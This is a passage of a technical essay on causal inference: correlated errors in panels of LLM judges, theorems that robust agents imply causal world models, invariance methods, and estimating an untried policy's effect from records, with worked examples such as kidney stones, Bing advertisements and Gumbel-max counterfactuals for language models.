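Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote matched the majority of 100 human annotators on 72% of items, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Better ways of weighting the votes, including a method Philip Dawid and Allan Skene introduced in 1979 to estimate observers' error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap. People disagree about many of these items, but difficulty shared across the judges explained less than half of the shortfall.

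*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that larger panels hardly help, since 32 judges were still worth only about two votes by this measure. Replacing one or two redundant members of a small panel helped more. It made the judges' errors noticeably more varied and the panel slightly more accurate.

Some researchers ask what models' answers can establish without assuming that their errors are independent. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ask two models about each claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. Counting these cases gives a guaranteed minimum for how often the two models accept the same false claim. The true rate can be much higher, because the count misses cases where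 both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since those answers don't contradict each other. Gorbett and colleagues prove that these answers cannot guarantee a higher minimum without labels showing which claims are true.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) keeps the independence assumption but rejects groups of classifiers whose answers produce impossible results under that assumption. This catches some correlated groups, but not the filters in the last row of the table, whose results are plausible. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) computes every evaluation that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, whether or not their errors are correlated. For the spam filters, it would keep all three rows.

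Checking 200 randomly chosen messages by hand would give filter A's accuracy to within about six percentage points. That is enough to tell the three rows apart, which no amount of unlabelled data can do. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes two families of newer estimators that use this principle, combining many machine labels with a small random sample of human ones. Their validity depends on how the researcher drew the sample, not on any assumption about how the model errs.

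Distribution shift remains a problem even then. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rate can depend on the work it is evaluating, so a rate measured on one AI agent does not in general apply to another. The paper proposes a protocol that corrects a judge's scores only where the labelled sample covers the agent in question, and otherwise gives a set of possible values instead of a single number. The protocol has not yet been run on real agent evaluations with live judges.

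## Does predicting well in many different worlds reveal the true causes?

Shpitser used the example of siblings' eye colours to argue against defining a causal relationship as a robust statistical correlation. The correlation could hold in town after town, but neither sibling's eye colour causes the other's, since both depend on their parents' genes.

It matters which towns they check. In a simplified model, a child has blue eyes only if she inherits two copies of a blue variant of one gene, and people choose partners regardless of eye colour. If the variant makes up a share f of the town's copies of that gene, the sister of a blue-eyed boy has blue eyes with probability (1 + f)²/4. That is 90% where f is 0.9 and 56% where f is 0.5, so the correlation is stable only across towns with similar gene pools. Intervening on the boy's eye colour would remove the correlation, since giving him coloured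 contact lenses would not change his sister's eyes. Steinhardt's standard of good predictions in many counterfactual worlds can therefore handle Shpitser's example if the worlds are varied enough. How varied they must be is a mathematical question with a partial answer.

### Agents that adapt to every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that a long enough list of worlds does reveal the causes. They consider an agent that makes one decision. Its utility depends on the decision and on some of the variables that describe the environment, and the agent may observe a few of these variables before deciding. A *policy* is a rule for turning observations into decisions. The *regret* of a policy is how much less expected utility it yields than the best policy.

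The environment then shifts. A *local intervention* changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value, adding 2 to it, or swapping heads and tails. A *mixture* picks one of several local interventions at random, with stated probabilities. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot practise under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She has to make good decisions there without first experimenting on the patients.

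Their Theorem 1 concerns an agent that chooses an optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments, these policies determine the causal graph, which shows what directly affects what, and its probabilities, for every variable that influences the utility, including those the agent never observes. "Almost all" again means that the exceptions have measure zero. One exception is an environment where a variable changes only the spread of outcomes and the agent cares only about their average.

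The theorem is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the best decision under an intervention is second-level information. It is still surprising that so little of that information is enough, since the observer sees only what the agent decides and never how any other variable responds.

### Finding the point where the decision switches

The two coins that agree on 80% of tosses show how the proof works. Let p be the probability that Y lands heads when someone places X heads up by hand. If X causes Y, p is 0.8, and if both coins follow a hidden third coin, p is 0.5. Without seeing either coin, an agent guesses heads or tails for Y and wins one point for a correct guess.

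We tell the agent that with probability q someone will place X heads up, and otherwise someone will place Y tails up. Y then shows heads with probability qp, so the agent should call heads only if qp is more than a half. As q rises from 0 to 1, the best call switches from tails to heads at

q* = 1 / (2p)

An agent that switches at 0.625 reveals that p is 0.8. If p is 0.5, the formula gives 1, so the agent prefers tails for every q below 1. The switching point lets us distinguish two mechanisms that we couldn't distinguish from any number of recorded tosses. To estimate it, Richens and Everitt's procedure draws many random values of q and counts how often the agent makes each decision.

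The full proof works backwards from the utility. The observer knows which variables enter the utility function and starts with one of them. To find out whether another variable is a direct cause of it, the observer changes that variable while holding all the others fixed. The observer then repeats this for each cause found, until there are no more causes to find.

Theorem 2 allows for some regret. When p is 0.8, an agent allowed to lose up to 0.1 points on average could switch anywhere between 0.56 and 0.69, and we would estimate p at between 0.73 and 0.89. If the permitted loss is 0.01, the estimate falls between 0.79 and 0.81. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The recovered graph may lack weak causal links, but it contains no false ones.

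Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a choice between two options and two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. Even when they let the agent's regret reach 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options, they recovered the correct causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They computed the agent's decisions from the true model instead of training an agent, so the experiment tests only the recovery procedure. It does not show that trained systems behave this way, or that the procedure would be practical with hundreds of variables.

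### What the theorem assumes

The shifts have to include changes to every relevant variable, even hidden ones. In the coin example, setting X and Y by hand shows that X does not affect Y, but to discover what the third coin does, we would need the agent's predictions in worlds where someone has set that coin. An agent that predicts well under a smaller range of shifts may still reveal some of the causal structure.

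The agent's decision must not change anything else that affects its utility. Calling a coin toss and classifying a photograph meet this condition, but driving a car does not. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, notes that under this condition the agent has no chain of consequences to reason through. The task must also have no single policy that is best in every environment, because otherwise an agent could do well everywhere without knowing anything.

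*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the agent receives the intervention as a direct input, whereas real agents have to detect changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known shift is easier, so adapting to an unknown shift also requires any knowledge that adapting to a known one does. Their reply is fair about what an agent must know, but in some settings no agent could meet the condition without being told about the shift, as with the agent that predicts the toss without seeing either coin.

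The post's other objection is to the term "world model". The proof shows that an outsider could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, but not that the agent contains such a model as a separate part and uses it. This seems to me a correct reading of the mathematics, and Richens and Everitt formally state only that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model.

### Later theorems with weaker assumptions

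Several follow-ups remove one or more of these conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, let the agent's decisions affect its environment, as when a robot moves the tools it works with. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, lists the remaining requirements: the observer must already know the utility function and the causal links immediately around the decision, and the agent must be optimal under every mixture.

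Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. They ask the agent to try an action n times in a given state, and to commit in advance either to at most k successes or to more than k. The value of k at which the agent changes its commitment reveals how likely the action is to succeed. If P is the true probability of a transition from one state to another, n is now the greatest number of sub-goals in a goal, and the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in the estimate of P is at most

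√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition happens half the time, we can estimate its probability to within 0.075 from an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes reveals nothing about transition probabilities, even if it is optimal.

Varying an agent's goals also reveals less about causes than varying its environment. If two features of the environment change together at each moment, the agent can plan perfectly without knowing which affects the other. It would need to know this only if someone intervened on one of them.

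| Result | What varies | How good the agent must be | What an observer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | The environment | Low regret under every shift | Causal graph and probabilities |
| Ceriscioli and Mohan | The environment | Optimal under every shift | The same, even if decisions affect the environment |
| Richens and colleagues | The goals | Limited failure rate on every goal | Effects of actions, if the agent sees everything |
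| Cifuentes | The goals | The same, but it may act randomly | Effects of actions, even if the agent sees only part |
| Nayebi | The goals | Low regret on average | Effects of actions, if the agent sees everything |

The last two results are from 2026. The result in Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* also requires far fewer goals than the original theorem. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* replaces the assumption of good performance on every goal with one of good average performance, which is closer to what developers can measure. He adds that when an agent sees only part of its environment, different hidden processes can lead to the same behaviour on all goals of limited length. Low regret then shows that the agent must remember certain distinctions, but recovering the hidden process takes further assumptions.

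Nayebi also proves that knowing the effect of every action is not generally enough to answer strict counterfactual questions. For instance, an agent would have no reason to act differently under the two rival models of the clinical trial.

### When there are only a few environments

A researcher usually has data from a few hospitals or towns, not from every possible mixture of interventions. Pooling the data is not enough, because equal samples from the two towns with different gene pools would give the sister of a blue-eyed boy an 82% chance of blue eyes, which is too low for one town and too high for the other. Invariance methods keep the environments separate and look for relationships that stay the same in all of them.

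*Invariant causal prediction*, which Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, starts from the idea that an outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere. As *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) explains, this assumes that no environment changes the mechanism that produces the outcome itself. The method takes each possible set of predictors S and tests whether the distribution of the outcome Y given those predictors is the same in every pair of environments e and f:

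P_e(Y | X_S) = P_f(Y | X_S)

It then reports only the variables that belong to every set that passes. For the sister's eye colour, the results would be as follows:

| Predictors | Towns with similar gene pools | Towns with different gene pools |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Fail |
| Brother's eye colour | Pass | Fail |
| Parents' genes | Pass | Pass |
| Both | Pass | Pass |
| **Reported causes** | **None** | **Parents' genes** |

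When the towns are similar, we would draw no false conclusion here, but we wouldn't find any causes either. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that, in general, the set of direct causes always passes the test, but other sets can pass too. It also proves that the direct causes are the only minimal set that passes if the environments meet certain conditions.

The method can also give a wrong answer. Suppose nobody recorded the parents' genes, and two teams in one town recruited families through their sons, one choosing mostly blue-eyed boys and the other mostly brown-eyed. The share of blue-eyed sisters would differ between the samples, so the empty set would fail. The brother's eye colour would pass, because it predicts his sister's equally well in both samples, and the method would report it as a cause. The mistake arises because the samples differ through selection rather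 than intervention, and because the real cause is missing from the data.

The amount of computation and data needed is a further obstacle. Thirty candidate variables give more than a billion sets to test. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) notes that finitely many environments can identify the right set under a suitable condition, but only with unlimited data. According to *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026), some earlier guarantees for recovering whole causal graphs needed the number of datasets to grow at least in proportion to the number of variables, and others needed it to grow without limit.

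### Invariant risk minimization

Photographs and text do not come with a list of candidate causes. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou and colleagues introduced in 2019, therefore tries to learn suitable features. It looks for a representation of the input on which, as *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) puts it, the optimal classifier is "identical for all environments". In its practical form, IRM trains a network Φ to minimise

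Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² ], evaluated at w = 1

R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w is a dummy multiplier on the network's output. The gradient measures how much the loss in that environment would change if we slightly rescaled the output there alone. If the gradient is zero in every environment, no such rescaling would reduce the loss. λ sets how heavily training penalises nonzero gradients.

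With too few environments, misleading features can pass the test together even if each would fail alone. Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels in two photographers' collections. In the first, the background matches the animal 90% of the time (grass for cows, sand for camels) and the weather matches it 70% of the time (cloud for cows, sun for camels). In the second, these percentages are swapped. Each cue's reliability therefore differs between the collections, but the number of cues pointing to a cow is equally reliable in both. If cows and camels are equally common and the cues are independent of each other given the animal, two cues for a cow are right 95% of the time in either collection. IRM could therefore keep both cues. In a third collection where each cue is right only 10% of the time, two cues for a cow would be wrong about 99% of the time.

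A third training collection with different reliabilities could expose this combination, but more misleading features would allow new ones. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) cite a theoretical analysis that ties IRM's failures to the number of environments and of dimensions in the misleading features. They write that V-REx, a variant that makes the losses in different environments as equal as possible, is more stable in practice. They also write that researchers designed these methods mainly for classifying images or tabular data, and had not adapted any of them to the fine-tuning of text-generating models that the paper studies.

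In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), giving a learned world model the correct causal graph made no direct difference when the model could observe everything, but reduced errors when the model could observe only part of the environment or when the layout changed. The paper calls learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensors with few interventions "practically intractable".

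### Competence comes first, and goals are an input

Richens and Everitt's theorem supports the central claim of Steinhardt's proposal. A system that performs well under a broad enough range of interventions cannot be badly wrong about the causes that matter to its task. But the theorem assumes the system already performs well and doesn't show how to achieve this. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not identify the causal structure, no learning algorithm can guarantee good performance under all these interventions. The system would need experiments, reports of other people's experiments, or correct assumptions.

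The theorem also takes the agent's goals as given. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the model. Their own method, like Richens and Everitt's, derives the model from the policy and the goal.

A wrong assumption about the goal would therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about the causes. In the coin example, a switch at 0.625 showed that X causes Y because a correct call earned one point, whether heads or tails. If a correct call of heads earned 2.2 points instead, an agent would also switch at 0.625 when both coins follow a hidden third coin and X does nothing. If the observer already knows the probabilities, switching points can reveal the stakes. Someone trying to learn what a shopper or a driver wants knows the probabilities at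 best, and often doesn't even know what she believes her actions will do.

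## When can the effect of an untried policy be computed from existing data?

A hospital that gives a treatment to some patients may want to know what would happen if it gave the treatment to all of them. It already has outcomes under the treatment, but doctors did not pick the treated patients at random. Statisticians have several methods for this problem, which differ mainly in what they assume about how the doctors chose. Predicting the effect of a charge on drivers is harder for a city that has never had one, because it needs data from a city that has tried a charge, or a model of how drivers decide.

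### Adjusting for recorded confounders

T is the option a patient got, Y is her recorded outcome, Y_t is the outcome she would have under option t, and X is what the hospital recorded about her before the choice. The standard method needs three assumptions.

*Consistency* means that if T = t, then Y = Y_t. Tian and Pearl (2013) describe it in *Probabilities of Causation* as the condition that setting a variable to the value it already had changes nothing. Consistency fails if "surgery" in the records covers two different operations and the new policy would use only one. It also fails when one case's outcome depends on the treatment others get, as when a driver's journey time under a charge depends on how many other drivers pay it.

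*Unconfoundedness* means that among patients with the same X, the choice of option is unrelated to Y_t. *Positivity*, or overlap, means that every option being compared had some chance of occurring in every group, so P(T = t | X = x) > 0. We can check positivity in the records, but we generally can't check the other two assumptions.

Together they turn a question about an intervention into one about the records:

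P(Y_t = 1) = Σ_x P(Y_t = 1 | X = x) P(x)

= Σ_x P(Y_t = 1 | T = t, X = x) P(x)

= Σ_x P(Y = 1 | T = t, X = x) P(x)

The second line follows from unconfoundedness, and positivity ensures that each group contains patients with T = t. The third line follows from consistency. The result, called the *adjustment formula*, weights the success rate in each group by the group's share of all patients, not its share of the patients who got that option.

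In the kidney-stone data that Bottou and colleagues describe, 357 of the 700 patients (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones.

| | Small stones | Large stones | Raw success | Adjusted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 | 192 of 263 | 78% | 83.3% |
| Less invasive procedure | 234 of 270 | 55 of 80 | 83% | 77.9% |

If every patient had surgery, the predicted success rate would be 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%. That is three percentage points higher than the 80.3% achieved by the doctors' actual mix of treatments. But the sampling error is large. The adjusted gap between the treatments is 5.4 points, plus or minus about 6.6.

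Splitting the data by stone size reversed the ranking, and Bottou and colleagues warn that splitting by a variable nobody recorded might reverse it again. A larger sample would not remove this risk.

X does not have to include every cause of the outcome, though. In the invented drug example, the doctors went by blood pressure alone, so among patients with the same blood pressure it was a matter of chance who got the drug. All the treated patients with high blood pressure survived, and 1.64% of the other treated patients. High blood pressure occurs in 23.75% of patients, so adjustment gives

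23.75% × 1 + 76.25% × 0.0164 = 25%

This is the correct survival rate if everyone takes the drug, even though nobody measured resistance, because the information the doctors acted on was recorded.

### Reweighting logged random choices

Unconfoundedness is a much safer assumption when choices were made at random and a computer logged the probabilities. The shop that discounted cold drinks on warm days could not separate the effect of the discount from that of the weather. Suppose instead that its till gives each customer a discount at random, with probability 0.2. Of 1,000 customers, 200 get the discount and 30 of them buy iced tea, while 80 of the other 800 buy it. The manager wants to know what share of customers would have bought iced tea if the till had given the discount with probability 0.7.

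*Importance weighting* answers this by counting each customer in proportion to how much more, or less, often the new policy would have made the same choice:

estimate = (1/n) Σ_i w_i y_i, where w_i = P*(t_i | x_i) / P(t_i | x_i)

P is the policy that generated the data, and P* is the new one. P gives a customer a discount with probability 0.2, and P* would do so with probability 0.7. Each discounted customer in the data therefore gets a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and any other customer gets 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The estimate for P* is (30 × 3.5 + 80 × 0.375)/1,000, or 13.5%. The weights need not account for the weather, because the draw that assigned discounts did not depend on it.

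The same formula works without a logged draw if we estimate the probabilities from the records, but then we must again assume unconfoundedness. If P is the share of patients in each stone-size group who had surgery, the formula gives 83.3% for surgery, the same as adjustment did.

The method becomes unreliable as overlap shrinks. Suppose the manager wants to evaluate giving everyone the discount, and 15% of customers would then buy iced tea. She has data on 1,000 customers.

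| Chance of a discount in the data | Discounted customers (average) | Weight of each | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2 | 1.7 points |
| 20% | 200 | 5 | 2.7 points |
| 2% | 20 | 50 | 8.6 points |
| 0.2% | 2 | 500 | 27 points |

In the last row, the estimate is zero about three times in four, because no discounted customer buys iced tea. A single purchase raises it to 50%. Estimates vary even more for sequences of decisions, because the weights multiply. If a new policy fixes ten choices in a row that the old one made by tossing a coin, only about one recorded sequence in 1,024 matches the new policy, and that sequence gets a weight of 1,024.

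Forecasting each customer's behaviour can reduce the variance. We average the forecasts under the new policy and use the weights only to correct the forecast errors. Good forecasts leave smaller errors for the large weights to magnify, and if the logged probabilities are right, even bad forecasts don't bias the estimate. Shpitser recommended this doubly robust approach to Steinhardt.

### Advertisements on Bing

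Bottou and colleagues used importance weighting because ordinary click data had misled them. Bing's system estimated how likely users were to click on each advertisement. Users clicked on the second advertisement on 7.5% of pages where the top one had a high estimate, and on 6.2% of pages where it had a low one. This suggests that a popular advertisement helps the one below it, but the relation reversed when they split the pages by the estimate for the second advertisement. Within both groups, users clicked on the second advertisement less often when the top one had a high estimate (4.8% against 5.1% in one group, and 15.6% against 18.1% in the other). The likely explanation is that people who search intending to buy click more on everything. Other confounders that nobody had thought of might have reversed the result again.

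They therefore added randomness to the system. An advertisement must reach a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results. For five weeks, the system multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They then used data from 22 million pages to estimate how many advertisements, clicks and dollars the average page would have produced with higher or lower reserves. They could check one of these estimates against a separate batch of pages where the reserves really were 18% lower, and it matched closely.

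The engineers discarded every page whose weight exceeded a limit, so that a few huge weights would not dominate the estimate. This introduces a bias, but it has a known maximum if the outcome has one. They could therefore report two intervals. The first reflects the limited number of pages and shrinks as more arrive. The second reflects conditions that the random multipliers rarely produced, and it grew sharply outside the range they had explored. If the second interval is wide, more data of the same kind will hardly narrow it, and the engineers have to randomise differently.

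Users see the advertisements but not the scores behind them, and many different multipliers would have put the same advertisements on the page. Bottou and colleagues therefore weighted each page by how likely the new policy was to display those advertisements, rather than how likely it was to draw the multiplier used for that page. Using this knowledge of the causal structure made the weights less extreme, so the same data supported accurate estimates for a much wider range of reserves.

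The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements, with no significant change in clicks or revenue. But the estimates describe what would have happened if neither users nor advertisers had reacted. Advertisers who lose a prominent position may change their bids, and then consistency fails, as it does for the driver whose journey depends on how many others pay.

### Instruments for hidden confounders

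Most existing data come from decisions that were not randomized. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, give the example of a doctor who chose treatments based partly on early warning signs or intuition that nobody recorded. These unrecorded factors are also related to the patient's outcome, so adjusting for the recorded ones leaves a bias of unknown size.

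An *instrumental variable* is something that influences the choice, shares no hidden causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the choice. Suppose that a clinic draws lots and sends half its patients a letter recommending a drug. Of those who get the letter, 60% take the drug and 58% recover. Of the rest, 20% take it and 50% recover. Writing Z = 1 for patients who got the letter and T = 1 for those who took the drug, the estimated effect is

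[E(Y | Z = 1) − E(Y | Z = 0)] / [E(T | Z = 1) − E(T | Z = 0)] = 8 / 40

or 20 percentage points. It does not matter that sicker or more careful patients may be more inclined to take the drug, because the lots spread them evenly across the two groups.

Instead of unconfoundedness, we now assume that the letter affects recovery only by changing who takes the drug. Drawing lots does not guarantee this, since a letter might also prompt patients to see a doctor sooner. If earlier visits raised recovery by four points, the drug's real effect would be only ten points. Such side effects bias the estimate more when the instrument is weak. If the letter had changed the behaviour of only 4% of patients, a side effect of one point would add 25 points to the estimate.

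If no patient refuses the drug because of the letter, the 20 points are the average effect only on patients whom the letter persuaded to take it. Predicting what would happen if everyone took the drug also requires assuming that the effect is similar for patients who would take it with or without the letter and for those who never would.

### Proxies for hidden confounders

A *proxy* is a recorded trace of the hidden confounder. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, that doctors treat 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the rest, and that nobody records severity. Treatment raises survival from 40% to 60% among the severely ill and from 70% to 90% among the rest, an effect of 20 points in both groups. The records show 66% survival with treatment and 64% without, a difference of only two points.

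A nurse's note on arrival gives the right severity 80% of the time. If we adjust for the note as though it were the severity itself, we get an effect of about seven points, which is better but still much too small. However, we can allow for the nurse's errors. The note describes 68% of treated patients as severely ill, so if s is the true share,

0.68 = 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s)

s = (0.68 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.8

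Applying the same step to the treated patients who survived gives the survival rate of all treated patients at each level of severity. Repeating this for untreated patients and then using ordinary adjustment gives the full 20 points.

If the nurse had guessed at random, the denominator would be zero and the note would be useless. With more than two levels of severity, the division becomes a matrix inversion, and the proxy needs at least as many distinguishable values as the confounder. Papers on this method call these requirements *invertibility* or *completeness* conditions.

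Usually nobody knows the nurse's error rates either. *Proximal* methods don't need them, but they do need a second proxy, such as a blood test. The treatment must not affect the note, and the test must be related to the note and to survival only through severity and the choice of treatment. These methods allow for something important having gone unrecorded, but they assume it left at least two separate traces in the data.

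Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use proxies to plan sequences of decisions from the records of an expert who knew more than the records contain. Their method corrects the estimated rewards for the hidden information, but its model of how one situation leads to the next is still an average over the expert's choices. The model's predictions could therefore be wrong for a planner whose choices are very different.

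Records sometimes show the wrong treatment because of late charting or coding mistakes. In *Learning from the Unseen*, Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026) use the patient's next recorded state as a proxy for the treatment she really got. They assume that the chart entry, the reward and the next state are independent of one another given the patient's current state and true treatment, and that the chart is more informative than a random guess. This is close to the reasoning about three spam filters, with the true treatment in place of the right answer. The independence assumption is strong here too, because a drug that happens to work unusually well for one patient may improve both the reward and her next readings.

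Unsupervised checks of such assumptions are rare, and simulations often assume that they hold. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares policies learned from simulated records affected by a hidden confounder. The policy that used a proxy for the confounder kept its high reward as the confounding grew stronger, while the standard policy got worse. But the standard policy was not given the proxy, which was only slightly noisy, so some of the difference may come from the extra information rather than from correcting for confounding.

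*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines instruments and proxies with data from several places, even if no single place's data would be sufficient. One example is driving, where unrecorded road conditions affect both when a driver brakes and whether she crashes. The method first works out which mechanisms are the same in the place where people will use the policy. It then estimates each policy's value as pessimistically as the data allow and picks the policy with the highest estimate. This pessimism protects against errors from small samples and poor coverage, but not against an instrument or proxy that violates its assumptions.

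### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Without an instrument or a proxy, the records still limit the answer. For a yes-or-no outcome, Tian and Pearl give the bounds

P(T = t, Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(T = t)) ≤ 1 − P(T = t, Y = 0)

As with the two coins, the lower limit comes from supposing that everyone who got another option would have failed under t, and the upper limit from supposing that they would all have succeeded. For the invented drug, survival if everyone takes it must lie between 21.5% and 92.5%, and survival if nobody does between 22.7% and 51.7%. The effect is therefore between a loss of 30 points and a gain of 70. The true effect is a loss of 15. With two options, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so records alone never show whether a treatment helps or harms on average.

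*Sensitivity analysis* falls between this and full unconfoundedness. It measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use a model with one parameter, here called Λ. Hidden factors may raise or lower a person's odds of getting the treatment by at most a factor of Λ, compared with the odds implied by her recorded characteristics, so Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding. For any larger value, they derive a formula for a policy's worst possible average outcome and choose the policy with the best worst case.

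Under this model, surgery's lead in the kidney-stone records could disappear once Λ reaches about 1.34, even if we ignore sampling error. The overall odds of surgery were even, and stone size raised or lowered them by a factor of more than three. An unrecorded factor that influenced the doctors far less than stone size did could therefore account for surgery's whole lead, if it was closely enough related to recovery.

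We cannot learn the true value of Λ from the data. Someone who knows how the doctors worked has to judge whether 1.34 is large, for example by comparing it with a recorded confounder such as stone size.

### What would have happened to one patient?

The quantities so far have all been averages. The earlier trial, with 50% recovery in each arm, fits both a drug that does nothing and one that helps half the patients and harms the other half. Let h be the share of patients the drug helps (they recover only with it) and k the share it harms (they recover only without it). Patients who recover either way count toward both recovery rates, so the rate with the drug minus the rate without it is h − k. The two rates are equal in this trial, so h equals k, but their shared value could be anything from 0% to 50%.

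In general, if a is the recovery rate with the drug and b the rate without it, Tian and Pearl show that

max(0, a − b) ≤ h ≤ min(a, 1 − b)

If 70% of patients recover with the drug and 50% recover without it, the drug helps between 20% and 50% of patients. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, a randomised trial cannot identify this share without strong, untestable assumptions. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that observational data alone give only an upper limit, since the drug could help only people who took it and recovered or who went without it and did not recover. For the invented drug, that limit is 70% and the true share is 7.5%.

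The usual extra assumption is *monotonicity*, which here means the drug never harms anyone. Then k is zero and h is a − b, so nobody benefits in the trial with 50% recovery in each arm, and exactly 20% benefit in the trial with 70% and 50%. Monotonicity is a strong assumption for a real drug, since many drugs have side effects that hurt some patients.

*Personalized Decision Making* (2022) shows that combining trials with passive records can also narrow the bounds, sometimes to a single number. Suppose that when patients like those in the 50–50 trial choose for themselves, half take the drug and everyone recovers. The patients who took it already make up the 50% who recover with the drug, so those who declined it would not have recovered with it. By the same reasoning, those who took it would not have recovered without it. The drug therefore helps half the patients and harms the other half,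 and each patient chooses as if she knows which half she is in.

Courts face a related question when they ask whether an exposure caused a particular person's illness. If there is no confounding and the exposure multiplies the risk by a factor RR, Tian and Pearl show that the probability that an exposed person who fell ill would otherwise have stayed well is at least

1 − 1/RR

Courts have often required RR to exceed 2, which guarantees a probability of causation above one half. This rule is cautious because the true probability can be much higher than the minimum. A drug with no average effect has an RR of 1 and a minimum probability of zero, but it may still have made some people ill.

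### Replaying a language model's random choices

Knowing the whole mechanism does not remove the difficulty. For example, anyone with a language model's weights can compute the probability of every next word and rerun the model as often as they like, but the probabilities do not determine what the model would have written on a particular occasion if someone had changed it beforehand.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, explain why with an example that has four numbered outcomes, which we replace here with words. A model completes a sentence with "milk" 25% of the time, "tea" 25%, "coffee" 30% and "juice" 20%. After a change to the model, these probabilities become 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Suppose the original model wrote "tea". What would the changed model have written with the same random draws?

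The answer depends on how a word is randomly drawn. One way is to lay the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick a random point. The order of the words on the line affects the counterfactual, even though it doesn't affect how often each word appears.

| How the model draws a word | What it would have written instead |
|---|---|
| Point on a line, in the order milk, tea, coffee, juice | Coffee |
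| Point on a line, in the order milk, tea, juice, coffee | Juice |
| Gumbel noise | Tea (77%) or juice (23%) |
| A fresh draw, unrelated to the original one | Tea (25%), coffee (25%) or juice (50%) |

All four methods match the model's probabilities before and after the change, so we could not tell them apart however many times we reran the model. The first answer looks wrong, because the change made "coffee" less likely and left the probability of "tea" unchanged. Oberst and Sontag propose *counterfactual stability* to rule out such cases, which allows an outcome to switch to another only if the change raised the odds of the new outcome relative to the original one.

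The *Gumbel-max* method satisfies this condition. It gives each word w a score ℓ(w), which is the logarithm of its probability up to a constant, adds an independent random number u(w) from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after Emil Gumbel, and picks the word with the highest total:

word = argmax_w [ℓ(w) + u(w)]

A counterfactual keeps the random numbers and changes only the scores. When there are only two possible outcomes, stability implies monotonicity. In the 50–50 trial, the drug leaves the odds unchanged, so under stability it changes nobody's outcome. If each patient's outcomes with and without the drug were independent draws, the drug would help 25% of patients.

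Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, apply the method to text that a model has already written. At each position, they draw a plausible total for the winning word and lower totals for all the other words, then subtract the scores to get the random numbers. They use these numbers to generate text from a modified model. An unmodified model would reproduce the original text exactly, so any difference comes from the modification.

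They used this to look for side effects of model edits, including one meant to make GPT2-XL, a small model, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 500 continuations of sentence openings from Wikipedia, most of them unrelated to the Louvre, and computed what the edited model would have written. A perfectly targeted edit would have left nearly all of them unchanged. This edit and a similar one about koalas were the most precise of the techniques they tried, but still changed the text by about 10–15%. Among 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions moved it to Rome and the rest left it in Paris. Other details also changed. In one case, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108.

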